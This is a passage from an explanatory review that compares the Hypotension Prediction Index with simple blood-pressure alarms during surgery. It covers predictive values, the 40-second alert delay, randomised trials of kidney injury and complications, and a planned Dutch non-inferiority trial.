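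Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) tested the overtreatment argument directly in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. Three of them had also co-written the makers' reanalysis. They used recordings from 91 surgical patients with 448 hypotensive events, made during operations in which the anaesthetists did not see the index. They counted an alert as correct only if it stayed active until hypotension began.

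The monitor sounds an alert as soon as the index reaches 85 and shows a pop-up message if the index stays there for 40 seconds. Ordinary pressure alarms sound immediately.

| Alert | Positive predictive value | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above, immediate | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

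The Hypotension Prediction Index's pop-up message is right twice as often as the immediate pressure alarm, which would be an advantage in the operating theatre. Most of that advantage comes from the message's 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips in pressure. When the pressure alarm also has to wait, the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 5, and the average warning time is the same for both.

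Rellum and colleagues give intervals of about 0.2 points either side of these figures, which is too narrow for data from 91 patients. A predictive value of 55.6% with 448 events implies roughly 800 alerts. Even if these were all independent, the interval would extend more than 3 points either way, so a 5-point gap could be largely chance. Rellum and colleagues caution that current monitors can't yet apply the 40-second condition to pressure and that nobody has tested such an alarm in a trial. These limitations support using the pop-up message over the immediate alarms available now, but they don't show that the pop-up is better because of the index's calculation.

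The pop-up message also appeared only 2.6 minutes before hypotension on average, compared with the 15 minutes that the validation studies examined. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, a study of intensive-care patients on dialysis, found an average delay of 103 seconds between alarm and event. Pressure averaged 63.4 mmHg at the time of correct alarms, so it had often already dropped below 65.

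Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the makers should revalidate the index or redevelop it from scratch. They would require it to clearly outperform a free alarm set at 70 to 75 mmHg. Later evidence supports that standard, because no comparison with matched alarm definitions has found more than a small advantage for the index.

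### Whether patients did better

Accurate prediction is useful only if doctors can act on it and the action helps. Most trials have compared care guided by the index with usual care, and they generally found less hypotension with the index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, a meta-analysis, estimates that the index shortened hypotension by about 16 minutes per patient, although results varied widely between trials. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a trial of 214 patients that found no difference. Clinicians in that trial acted on only about half of the alarms.

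These trials can't show that the index's predictions caused the improvement. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that an extra alarm makes doctors pay more attention to blood pressure, and that an ordinary pressure alarm at 75 mmHg might have the same effect. Usual care typically has an alarm at 65 mmHg, which sounds when hypotension has already begun. The trial groups therefore differed in how early the alarm sounded, as well as in whether a model or a threshold rule triggered it.

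The evidence on complications is less favourable. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals to either usual care or care guided by the index.

| Outcome | Index-guided care (459) | Usual care (458) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
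| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The interval for the relative risk of kidney injury runs from 0.54 to 1.49, so a substantial benefit or harm is still possible. The trial didn't record blood pressure during the operations or whether doctors followed the protocol. The index may not have prevented hypotension, or preventing it may not have protected the kidneys.

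A smaller trial points towards the latter explanation. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. Index-guided care clearly reduced hypotension, but five patients in that group had kidney injury, compared with three under standard care. With so few cases, this trial alone provides little evidence about kidney injury.

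Two larger trials, IMPROVE-multi and PRETREAT, raise the same doubt about preventing hypotension in general, though neither tested the index. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that neither improved patients' outcomes. IMPROVE-multi randomised 1,142 patients in Germany to individualised blood-pressure management or a control group. *Proactive vs reactive treatment of hypotension during surgery* describes PRETREAT, which set higher pressure targets, up to 90 mmHg, for patients at higher risk of hypotension.

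These results matter for the choice of alarm because the treatment threshold depends on the benefit *B*. If preventing a short fall in pressure does little for the patient, *B* is small and treatment is worthwhile only when the risk is high. Two out of three alarms are false with both methods, so neither alarm would then be a good reason to give a drug, although either might still be a reason to check the patient.

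### A trial of one alarm against the other

*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, a protocol published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in early 2026, describes a randomised trial in the Netherlands that compares the two directly. The trial assigns 142 patients to one of two alarms. One sounds when the index exceeds 85, and the other when mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg. Both groups have the same monitor, with part of the screen covered so that the anaesthetists don't know which alarm they are hearing, and the anaesthetists decide for themselves whether to treat.

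The main outcome combines the depth and duration of hypotension. The trial has a *non-inferiority* design, so it tests whether the pressure alarm is worse than the index by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits the comparison because the alarm is simpler and cheaper, and needs only to be about as good. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

The trial is too small to compare complications reliably. If 7% of patients had kidney injury, as in the usual-care group of the 917-patient trial, each group would have about five cases. Onderzoek met Mensen, the Dutch trial register, lists only the two alarm groups and none with the usual alarm at 65. If the two alarms do equally well, hospitals will have a reason to use the cheaper one, but they still won't know whether either is better than usual care.
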